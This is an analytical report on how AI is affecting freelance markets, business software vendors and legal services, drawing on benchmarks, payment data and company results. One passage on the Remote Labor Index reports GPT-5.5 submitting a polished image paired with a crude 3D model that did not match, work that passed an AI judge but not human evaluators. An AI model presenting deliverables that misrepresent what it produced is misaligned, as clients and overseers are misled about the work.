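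Those budgets matter because freelance work is cheap. Under the earlier formula, a client who pays a freelancer whenever the AI fails saves money only if the attempt and the checking cost less than the AI's success rate multiplied by the freelancer's price. At Fable 5's success rate, the break-even cost is $100 for the average project and about $32 for the median one, both below the $150 limit. Many attempts presumably cost less than the limit, and a client who can tell in advance which jobs suit AI would do much better. But the calculation also assumes that the client catches every failure and that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, although Manus's successes were worth only about $287 each.

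Catching failures takes work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human evaluators. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A client would have to open the model in the right software to notice. In the original tests, evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, and they could compare it with a professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have.

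### Matching an expert on a set task

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), starts from occupations instead of marketplaces. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, each with a request and a finished product and often with reference files. A task takes an expert about seven hours.

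For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's and the AI's work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the public leaderboard also reports a lower score that counts only wins. Graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

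The newest scores come from companies that have reused OpenAI's tasks with other methods, so they can't be compared directly with the 47.6%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how a panel compares models' work in pairs and how the results are turned into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 as the reference point. With a gap of 266 points, the panel should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time. But because the reference point is another AI model, a buyer can't tell from the ratings how close either model is to a human expert.

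Mercor, which hires experts to produce data for AI developers, has tested models both on the public tasks and on new ones it keeps private. It doesn't define its score clearly, but the differences are large:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

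Fable 5 has the lowest public score of the five and the highest private one. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks, on purpose or by accident, in which case the private scores are a better guide to what a client would get. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the order changes. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new tasks.

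### Why the scores are so far apart

In late 2025 the best AI scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, even though both tests count a tie with the human as a success. Part of the gap arises because the Remote Labor Index asks for whole projects, where one bad part can spoil the result. For example, a client who orders a floor plan, furniture layouts and matching pictures won't be happy if the pictures show a different room. If a project has eight parts and AI does each acceptably 80% of the time, it completes the whole project only 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power), assuming the failures are independent.

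Length alone explains little, however, because AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as the time a person needs goes up. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but AI still can't do, while current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks typically end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Much of the Remote Labor Index is design, video and 3D work, which requires an agent to operate graphical software and look critically at the result.

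GDPval also supplies the full context of each task, and models do worse with less of it. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, so part of what they pay for is help working it out. Scores on bounded tasks and long projects can also move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor on the firm's version of GDPval but about 90 points higher on simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra took far fewer steps on each GDPval task than its predecessor, which may be why it did worse there.

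Both tests leave out work that depends on talking to people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires working with a client or a team, and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. GDPval excludes tasks that require personal data, a company's own software or knowledge that nobody has written down. So a perfect score on either test wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. Clients might also stop hiring people even if AI scores low.

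The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to benchmarks for the second of these reasons. Its *AI Dark Output* argues that AI only has to be good, cheap and reliable enough to replace the worker the client would otherwise have paid. Somebody who needs a passable product description may not care that a professional would write a better one. Neither test measures whether a client would accept worse work for a tenth of the price, which is why the spending data are important.

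### What clients have stopped buying

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, the best-studied marketplace, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post about their study, reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study also found that a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hire, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Clients who still hired in these categories moved towards cheaper freelancers.

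Later figures are worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites counts by the data firm Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and all postings by 19.1%. Postings can fall without spending falling, and a weak market or a rival platform could also reduce them. But Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which AI usually fails, are also in that price range, since the median project cost $200. The work clients have stopped buying is presumably more like translating an ordinary document or writing product descriptions.

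Some spending has moved to new kinds of freelance work. According to Huxiu, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average revenue per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total revenue from them rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both would like clients to buy the two together. Nearly half of the new AI-related jobs in IT call for expert-level experience, so they are little use to beginners who have lost small translation jobs.

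### Three cents for a dollar

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines whether clients who stop hiring freelancers buy AI instead, which marketplace data can't show. It uses data from Ramp, the payments firm where Stevens works, which handles card payments and bank transfers for thousands of American companies. The data run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The study includes firms that paid at least one of seven freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI spending means payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

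Across the sample, the marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on marketplaces three years later.

To measure how far AI replaced freelance work, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how much they relied on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, then compared each group's change in spending with that of the least reliant group. The replacement rate is a group's rise in AI's share of spending divided by its fall in the marketplaces' share, both relative to the least reliant group. It estimates how many dollars a firm added in AI spending for each dollar it cut from marketplace spending.

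Stevens reports that the most exposed group spent $0.03 on AI for each dollar it cut from freelance spending, and the next group spent $0.30. The next group's fall in freelance spending is statistically significant only in the last quarter. The $0.03 figure is also approximate. AI's share in the most exposed group rose by 0.8 percentage points while the marketplaces' share fell by 15, a ratio of about $0.05 per dollar, and Stevens elsewhere describes the saving as 20 to 25 times, which is equivalent to $0.04 to $0.05. Stevens thinks the true figure most likely lies between the two groups' figures.

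The paper is unclear about which firms are in these groups. Stevens calls them quartiles, which would each hold a quarter of the firms, but describes the top group as firms that put at least 75% of all their spending into marketplaces, which few companies do. The results don't fit that description well, because firms that started at 50 to 75% cut the share by only two percentage points, even though most firms in the sample stopped using marketplaces altogether. The numbers would make more sense if each group were a quarter of the firms, ranked by reliance on marketplaces. In that case, the most exposed firms are much more ordinary than the description suggests.

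A bigger problem is that some of the fall would have happened without AI. Stevens ranked firms by their marketplace spending in a single quarter. A start-up that hired freelancers to build its website in that quarter would rank high and then spend less. A growing company may also hire its own designers and buy more of everything else, which shrinks the marketplaces' share of its spending even if it pays freelancers as much as before. Stevens acknowledges one warning sign: the most exposed firms' marketplace spending was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. If their spending was falling before ChatGPT, the study attributes too much of the later drop to AI and underestimates the cost of replacing freelancers with it.

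Missing costs have the same effect. The data don't include payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for AI, the computers a firm rents to run its own models, or the engineers who set them up. They also leave out the time employees spend writing instructions and checking the results, which could easily cost more than the AI. Three cents is therefore only the price of the AI, and the full cost may be several times higher. But even at 30 cents, a client would have a strong reason to switch.

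The ratio doesn't apply to all AI spending. In Stevens's sample, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the new AI spending can't have come out of freelance budgets. That spending may have replaced other purchases or employees' time, or paid for work that nobody did before.

### What freelancers lose

When clients spend a dollar less on a freelance marketplace, wages fall by less than a dollar. The newsletter writer amkhal, in *30x in 15 Months*, estimates that only 60 to 80 cents of that dollar was pay for work, because platforms take fees and contractors have overheads and margins. Displaced freelancers also find other clients, take a job or accept lower rates. If a client cuts $1,000 of marketplace spending, freelancers might lose $600 to $800 of pay. If they replace half of that elsewhere, the lasting loss is $300 to $400.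 At Stevens's lower ratio, the AI company receives $30 and the client keeps most of the other $970.

amkhal uses this reasoning to estimate job losses across the economy. The estimate takes $69 billion a year of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, assumes that 40% of it replaces human work, and assumes that each of those dollars removes $12 of labour income. Dividing by an average wage of $100,000 gives 3.3 million jobs. But amkhal's own range for the $12 runs from $2 to $23, which would give anything from about 550,000 jobs to 6.3 million. The method also applies a ratio from freelance marketplaces to all AI revenue, and freelancers are unusually easy to replace. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives the reasons: a client can let a contract expire without severance pay, and freelance jobs are usually well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company.

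Companies that buy a lot of AI don't seem to be shrinking their own staff. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's payment data to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. The firms that spent most heavily on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Light users saw no significant change. Companies that already expected to grow may have bought more AI, so the result doesn't prove that AI creates jobs. It is consistent with firms cutting outside help before employees, and a few displaced freelancers may have found work at these companies.

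### Work that leaves the accounts

When AI replaces a freelancer or a service firm, the value of the work may vanish from economic statistics. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a company that pays $10,000 for an outside human resources service. If an AI provider takes over the service and still charges $10,000, the output stays in the national accounts, but no one receives it as wages. SemiAnalysis calls this "captured output" and expects it only where a seller has enough market power to keep its price up as costs fall. If the company instead does the work itself with $10 of AI, the $10,000 sale disappears and GDP falls by $9,990, according to SemiAnalysis, which calls work that the accounts miss "dark output."

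That isn't generally right when the buyer is a business, because GDP adds up value added, not sales. Suppose the company sells $100,000 of goods to households and buys nothing except the service, and the AI provider's only purchase is $10 of AI from a model developer:

| Value added | People provide the service | AI provider keeps the old price | Company uses AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $90,000 | $90,000 | $99,990 |
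| Service provider | $10,000 | $9,990 | $0 |
| AI developer | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Total (GDP) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The $9,990 moves from the service industry to the company's profit, and GDP stays the same. If the company passes the saving on, its customers pay $9,990 less for the same goods. GDP in dollars then falls unless customers spend the money on something else, but a good price index would show that the goods became cheaper and real output hadn't changed.

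SemiAnalysis's arithmetic does work for households, whose purchases count directly in GDP. A basic will that costs $150 from a lawyer might cost 50 cents with AI. Consumer spending on legal services then falls by $149.50, although the household has the same will. The arithmetic also works for companies' software, which national accounts treat as investment. If a company replaces a $10,000 custom program with one it makes itself with a few dollars of AI, measured investment falls even if the new program is just as good.

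Adjusting for inflation can make the error worse. Statisticians have no standard unit of legal work, so they divide law firms' receipts by an index of legal prices. When AI takes over the simplest documents, lawyers are left with the difficult, expensive ones. A survey of their charges may then record a price increase, which will make the same receipts look like less output. SemiAnalysis also points to work that nobody would have bought at the old price. If a literature review costs $2 instead of $2,000, people may order one before every meeting, and the accounts will record only $2 for each.

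SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could help with or take over tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion a year in labour. It describes this as labour exposed to AI, not as lost jobs or missing GDP, and says that most of its evidence so far is of AI helping workers, not replacing them. The estimate rests mainly on companies' public claims that they use AI for such tasks. SemiAnalysis would find it more convincing if a firm had successfully defended AI's work in court or an insurer had agreed to cover AI's mistakes, but it has found no example of either.

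## Business software

Replacing the software that holds a company's payroll or sales records takes far longer than ending its use of freelancers, which it can do when the current project finishes. That has helped make business software a market of about $1.4 trillion a year. AI could still reduce what software vendors earn, and investors sold the vendors' shares heavily in early 2026 for that reason. ServiceNow and Salesforce, the two large vendors with the clearest results, were still growing in the autumn, but both forecast slower growth in new contracts.

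### How a subscription earns money

Companies rent most of their business software, usually for a yearly fee per seat. A seat is a licence for one employee to use the program. A client with 1,000 seats at $100 a month each pays $1.2 million a year. Salesforce, whose programs track customers and sales, grew large this way, as did ServiceNow, whose programs route requests to IT and personnel departments.

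A software vendor spends most of its money writing the program and winning clients, and little on serving each additional user, so it profits mainly from clients who stay. Clients usually stay because of what economists call switching costs, the work of moving years of records, retraining staff and reconnecting every other program that uses the data.

Small differences in client retention lead to large differences in revenue over time. A vendor that keeps 98% of its revenue each year would have 82% of its original revenue after ten years without new sales. At 92% it would have 43%, and at 85% only 20%.

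### What AI does to the seat

Seat pricing worked because the number of people using a program was a fair guide to how much work was done with it. User numbers become a poor guide when AI agents do the work. If the client with 1,000 seats uses AI to do the work of 300 employees and lets them go, it needs only 700 seats, and the vendor loses $360,000 a year. This can happen without the client making any decision about software. The vendor may even have sold the client the AI. ServiceNow, for example, offers an AI agent for the IT help desk, whose staff use the seats it sells.

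AI also makes it cheaper for a rival to copy a program's features. Suppose a newcomer offers the same functions at half the price, saving a client $600,000 a year, and switching costs $1 million. The client recovers that cost in 20 months, or in ten if AI also halves the cost of moving the data. The rival can also be an established company. ServiceNow, for example, sells customer-management software, which is Salesforce's main business. On ServiceNow's October results call, its chief executive, Bill McDermott, claimed that companies were replacing older customer-management systems with ServiceNow's (金融界, *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, Chinese translation).

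The client can also write the program itself. This possibility frightened investors most, and it depends on how much of the cost of owning software comes from writing it.

### Two rewrites, and what they leave out

Writing code has become very cheap. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub, a code-hosting service, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000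 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

That AI bill comes to about 15 cents a line. A team of eight engineers, at $250,000 each per year, would have cost $3 million if the work had taken a year and a half. The AI bill plus a full year of one such engineer is $370,000, a saving of nearly 90%, though counting the supporting team's time would reduce it somewhat. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools, both have an interest in the story.

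These jobs were also favourable because the engineers already had a working program, so they could run the old and new versions side by side and look for differences. A company that wants to replace its claims system can look at the old system but not its source code, and often nobody there can explain why the system works as it does.

The bigger difference is the work that remains after the code is written. Somebody has to fix the program when a tax rule changes or a connected system is updated, and be on call when it fails on the last day of the quarter. Salesforce is responsible for finding and patching security flaws in its own software, while a flaw in a home-made program may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Banks and hospitals must show auditors who can see which records and who approved each change. The old records also have to be moved into the new program without errors. The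 Bun and Copilot agent rewrites didn't require this because neither replaced a client's records system.

Here is an invented but plausible comparison for the client with 1,000 seats, over five years. The subscription costs $6 million.

| Cost of a home-made program | Before AI | AI cuts coding by 90% | AI also cuts upkeep by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing it | $5.00 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
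| Moving data and retraining staff | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Upkeep, security and compliance | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $3.75 million |
| Total | $11.00 million | $6.50 million | $5.25 million |
| Per year | $2.20 million | $1.30 million | $1.05 million |

In the middle column, the client should still renew even though AI has removed nearly all the cost of writing the program. A modest saving on upkeep then changes the answer. The Bun and GitHub figures are impressive, but they concern the cost of writing software, which no longer has much effect on the decision. Evidence that AI can maintain a large program for years, cheaply and without serious failures, would be more useful.

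### A discount without a line of code

The client in the last column can ask the vendor for a lower price without building anything, by showing its estimate that building would cost $1.05 million a year. Before AI, a threat to build would not have been credible, because building cost almost twice as much as renewing. Now the vendor has to cut its price by 12.5% to make renewal cheaper.

That discount reduces the vendor's revenue by $150,000 a year, while its costs stay the same. If the vendor was earning an operating profit of 20% on the contract, or $240,000, it now earns $90,000. It has lost more than 60% of its profit on the account, even though the client has kept the same number of seats.

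The threat has to be believable, and many clients can't make it so. A large bank can plausibly tell Salesforce that it will write and defend its own customer-relations system, but a regional hospital chain with six programmers can't say the same about a patient-relations system. Discounts also arrive slowly, because a client can usually ask for one only when its contract ends. With three-year contracts, about a third of clients renew each year, so even if every renewing client won 12.5% off, the vendor's revenue would fall by only about 4% in the first year.

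### The sell-off of early 2026

Share prices fell before any of this showed up in companies' results. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes The Economist as reporting that by late February, software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year, while the S&P 500 was about where it had ended 2025. IBM's shares fell 13% on February 23. Investors had been watching the progress of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and, unlike before, worried that AI would work too well.

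One trigger was an imagined history of an AI-driven crisis, which the firm Citrini Research had just published. It included an invented ServiceNow report for October 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's market fall may have been the first that a self-published story helped to cause.

The Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, put a wider version of the fear to its panel of finance experts, asking whether an AI productivity boom over five years would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist on the panel, objected that large organisations could not possibly change as fast as Citrini imagined. His objection is about speed, though, and a share price is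 supposed to reflect profits for decades.

### Results through the autumn

If many clients had begun leaving, the damage should have appeared by the third quarter. The table compares ServiceNow's results for July to September and Salesforce's for August to October with those of a year earlier. The 2025 figures come from ServiceNow (2025) and Salesforce (2025), and the 2026 figures come from 金融界 and from Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Contracted revenue is revenue under signed contracts that the vendor expects to book within twelve months.

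| | ServiceNow (subscriptions) | Salesforce (all revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 quarter | $3.30 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Revenue, 2026 quarter | $3.99 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Yearly growth, 2025 quarter | 21.5% | 9% |
| Yearly growth, 2026 quarter | 21% | 13% |
| Growth in contracted revenue, 2025 quarter | 20.5% | 11% |
| Forecast growth in contracted revenue, end of 2026 | 18.5% | 9% |

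Neither company was close to shrinking. Salesforce's growth seemed to accelerate mostly because it bought Informatica, a data-management company, in November 2025. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of the quarter's revenue to Informatica. Without that revenue, growth was between 8 and 9%, about the same as a year earlier. Some of that remaining growth came from higher prices. Salesforce raised the list prices of its main editions by an average of 6% in August 2025, and such increases reach clients gradually as they renew. Some of ServiceNow's growth also came from acquisitions, including the security firm Armis.

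The contracted figures cover a later period and are less encouraging. Both companies expect growth about two points below the 2025 figure. Investors reacted badly. ServiceNow's shares fell 27% the day after its report (EconoTimes, *ServiceNow Finance Chief Urges Companies to Set Rules for AI Use*, 2026), even though the company had raised its forecast for the year. By November 17 they were down 38%, a loss of about $59 billion (Phillips, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*, 2026). Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in the hours after its December report.

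If ServiceNow's revenue grew by 18.5% a year for ten years instead of 21%, it would end up 19% lower, which would account for about half of the 38% fall in the share price. To justify the rest, growth would have to slow further or profit margins would have to shrink. ServiceNow's operating margin did drop from 17% to 9.5%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to the cost of acquisitions. ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, told EconoTimes that the story of AI disrupting business software is false. The results so far support her claim, but the share price depends on what investors expect of later results.

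ServiceNow's renewal rate was 98%, against 97% a year earlier, and Webull's *ServiceNow (NOW) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) attributes the lower figure to the closure of one large federal agency. ServiceNow's annual reports define the rate so that only clients who leave altogether reduce it. A client that drops 300 seats or wins a 12.5% discount counts as fully renewed. The 98% is therefore good evidence that clients are not leaving en masse for rivals or software they build themselves, but it doesn't show whether they are cutting seats or bargaining harder. Salesforce was losing about 8% of revenue a year in late 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

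Seat counts would settle part of the question, but neither company gives one in its quarterly results. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called seats "durable" on the December call. Widespread discounts should reduce profit margins, but Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. This suggests that large discounts were not yet common, unless savings elsewhere offset their effect.

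Both companies also say that clients are signing longer contracts. That may be a sign of confidence, but longer contracts also delay the point at which a client can threaten to leave. A vendor worried about 2028 would have good reason to offer a discount now in exchange for a longer commitment. Many of the clients renewing in 2026 signed in 2023, which matters when using those renewals to test the effect of 2026 AI.

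ServiceNow and Salesforce are probably the business software vendors least threatened by AI, because so many of their clients' other programs depend on the records they hold. A small vendor that sells one function is easier to copy. Investors didn't seem to make that distinction on the day ServiceNow's shares fell more than 24%. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports falls of more than 3% at DocuSign, which sells electronic signatures, and more than 2% at GitLab, which sells tools for programmers. Workday, a much larger vendor of personnel software, fell more than 6%.

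Salesforce has been buying smaller vendors. During the quarter it agreed to pay about $5.6 billion for Braze, which makes marketing software, and $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. It also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, another customer-service company. Salesforce has thousands of programmers and ample access to AI, and could have copied all three companies' software for a tiny fraction of the $11.9 billion total. It was evidently also paying for their clients, data and staff, or to save time. Because Salesforce is unusually able to build its own software, its purchases are evidence in favour of buying over building, though acquirers often overpay.

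### Charging for work instead of people

Vendors can protect themselves from clients' falling headcounts by charging for what their software does. They can charge by use, for each action or request an AI agent handles, or by result, only when the agent succeeds. Fin's customer-service agent, for example, launched in 2023 at 99 cents for each query it resolved.

Suppose each of the 300 people the client let go had handled 2,000 requests a year, and AI now handles all 600,000. The vendor can replace its lost $360,000 by charging 60 cents per request, or 80 cents if running the AI costs it 20 cents per request. If each employee cost $60,000 a year, the client was paying $30 in labour per request and would still gladly pay $5. At that price the vendor collects $3 million, more than eight times what the seats brought in.

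Vendors talk enthusiastically about the change because it lets them charge against the wage budget. They may not be able to keep a price of $5, since any rival whose costs are 20 cents can offer $4, and then $3.

Pricing by use also makes the vendor's income less steady and the client's bill less predictable than pricing by seat. The vendor's income can fall in a month when clients use the software less, and a badly designed agent that takes ten steps instead of two may cost the client more. Pricing by result means the client doesn't pay for the extra steps, but it creates arguments about what counts as a result, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat window looks much like one whose problem has been solved.

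The large vendors are offering several pricing models at once. Salesforce began by charging $2 per conversation for Agentforce, its line of AI agents, then added charges per action and licences per employee. In September, LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) reported that Salesforce was revising its prices again, at the risk of new friction with clients. The company also sells more expensive seats that include AI, and Salesforce (2026) reported that orders for these more than doubled from one quarter to the next. ServiceNow has added a help-desk product that charges only by use, and McDermott told investors that the company was moving further towards that model.

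Business software companies still earn much less from AI than from their older products. Agentforce was bringing in more than $1.5 billion a year by July, about 3% of Salesforce's revenue, and Salesforce had just started counting two other products in that figure. ServiceNow expects AI contracts worth $1.7 billion a year by the end of 2026, roughly a tenth of its subscription revenue. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, credits pricing and packaging as well as new products for that growth, so some of it may be existing spending relabeled as AI.

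### Whether cheaper software means more of it

The optimistic case is that companies have always wanted far more software than they could afford. A haulage firm with 40 employees might run its delivery schedule on a spreadsheet because a custom program would cost $200,000. At $5,000, it would buy one, and then probably another for maintenance and a third for invoices. In Bessen's history of the textile industry, demand for cloth grew in the same way.

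There is some evidence that AI gives existing programs more work. Millward (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* that AI agents' calls to Salesforce's programs rose sixfold, which Benioff takes as proof that AI increases the need for them. Mastantuono similarly argues that every AI agent a client adds is one more thing for ServiceNow, whose products keep track of a company's computer systems, to monitor and secure. That seems right, and it gives such a vendor an advantage.

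But Salesforce's revenue grew by only 11% in the quarter for which Benioff reported the sixfold rise in use. Total spending on software could also grow much more slowly than use. The haulage firm would have to buy 40 programs at $5,000 each to spend the $200,000 that one used to cost, and it was never going to spend that much.

The money may not reach a software company at all. If the haulage firm's manager describes the schedule to Claude and gets a working program, Anthropic earns a few dollars and no software vendor earns anything. Vendors that hold a client's records are in a stronger position, because a new program usually needs those records, but even they now have to share the client with AI companies. In December, Salesforce released a plug-in that lets employees update their sales records by talking to ChatGPT, after similar arrangements with Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.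 The data and permissions stay with Salesforce, but an employee who uses the plug-in may never open Salesforce again. At the next renewal, the client can then ask why it is paying two companies for that employee's seat.

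## Legal services

Lawyers are harder to replace than software vendors because only licensed people may do some legal work, and courts hold them responsible for it. Large American law firms have so far benefited from AI. Their revenue rose by 12.4% in the first half of 2026, and their lawyers worked more hours than a year earlier. Cheap AI probably has a better opportunity among households and small businesses, many of which now seek no help with their legal problems.

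### What AI does in a commercial dispute

Suppose a manufacturer wants compensation from a supplier for faulty parts. Its lawyers can now use AI at every stage, but for some tasks much more than others:

| Task | What AI can do | What the lawyer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find and summarise cases and statutes | Confirm that each case exists and supports the point |
| Document review | Sort thousands of emails and contracts | Check samples and decide borderline cases |
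| Drafting | Write a first version of a letter, contract or brief | Fit it to the facts and the client's aims |
| Negotiation | Compare wording and suggest replies | Decide what to concede |
| Advice | Set out the options and their risks | Recommend one and answer for it |
| Court work | Prepare timelines and outlines of arguments | Sign the papers and appear before the judge |

Document review is one of the easier legal uses of AI to check. Each side in a lawsuit has to search its own files for material the other side is entitled to see. When software does this search, lawyers can read a random sample of the files it rejected and count the mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this search as well studied, with established ways to measure reliability. It found few studies of other legal uses of AI, and none on negotiation or courtroom argument. In one study, law professors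 generally preferred AI's answers on contract law to those of other professors, but this doesn't show that the answers were right.

AI does worse at legal research. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which general-purpose models gave false answers to at least 58% of legal queries. Commercial research tools, which search a legal database before answering, gave false answers to 17 to 33%, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of such errors. Newer models haven't reliably fixed this. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These tests don't cover the much stronger models OpenAI has released since.

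Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew every year. They also inserted mistakes into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test whether AI could find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4%. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Real briefs presumably contain fewer mistakes than these excerpts, so an even larger share of its warnings would be wrong. A lawyer could use such a checker to decide where to look first, but would still need to do the reading.

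Lawyers say AI saves them time. In a February 2026 survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, more than half of the lawyers using AI said they were finishing research, drafts and document review faster. In another 2026 survey, described by the legal news site Above the Law, 14% of respondents reported saving six to ten hours a week. Only 6% reported no benefit, down from 16% a year earlier. These are lawyers' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

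### Who may sell legal work, and who answers for it

Each American state restricts the practice of law to people it has licensed. A company can sell AI to lawyers, or general information and forms to the public, but it takes a legal risk if it uses AI to advise a particular tenant about a lease. In most states, people who aren't lawyers also can't own a law firm or share its fees, so an AI company can't simply hire lawyers and sell their advice as its own.

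These rules protect law firms' revenue much better than they protect lawyers' jobs. They allow a licensed partner to use AI for work that five junior lawyers used to do, as long as the partner supervises it. They also allow a bank's own lawyers to use AI instead of sending work to a law firm. Many people use chatbots to prepare their own cases, which the rules also allow.

Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle. In its 2024 guidance, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its users. Law firms can largely solve this by buying tools that keep each client's data separate. The problem is harder for someone who uses a consumer chatbot instead of a lawyer, because the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer may not cover the chat.

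Clients can also sue a lawyer for bad advice, and the lawyer's insurer may pay, whereas AI vendors usually disclaim liability for such losses. England's Law Society, which represents solicitors, said in October that they remain accountable when they use AI and can't blame the software, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), a blog post about the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), argues that firms will have to show they were in control of the systems they used.

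Courts are the strictest because a named person must take responsibility for every filing. In September, an English tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in his own disciplinary case (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are real, and the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers.

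These duties set a minimum cost that cheaper AI can't reduce. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends ten minutes confirming each of the 40 cases cited in a brief, the checking costs about $3,300, even if AI wrote the brief for free. That is a small expense in a $50 million dispute but more than many household disputes are worth.

### Openings in England and Arizona

England reserves only a few legal activities for authorised people, including conducting court cases and some property and probate work. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, with some exceptions such as immigration. This is why the British government could recently cite three unregulated companies as examples of AI widening access to justice. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, lists them as amicable, which handles divorces; Valla, which handles employment problems; and Contend,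 whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents.

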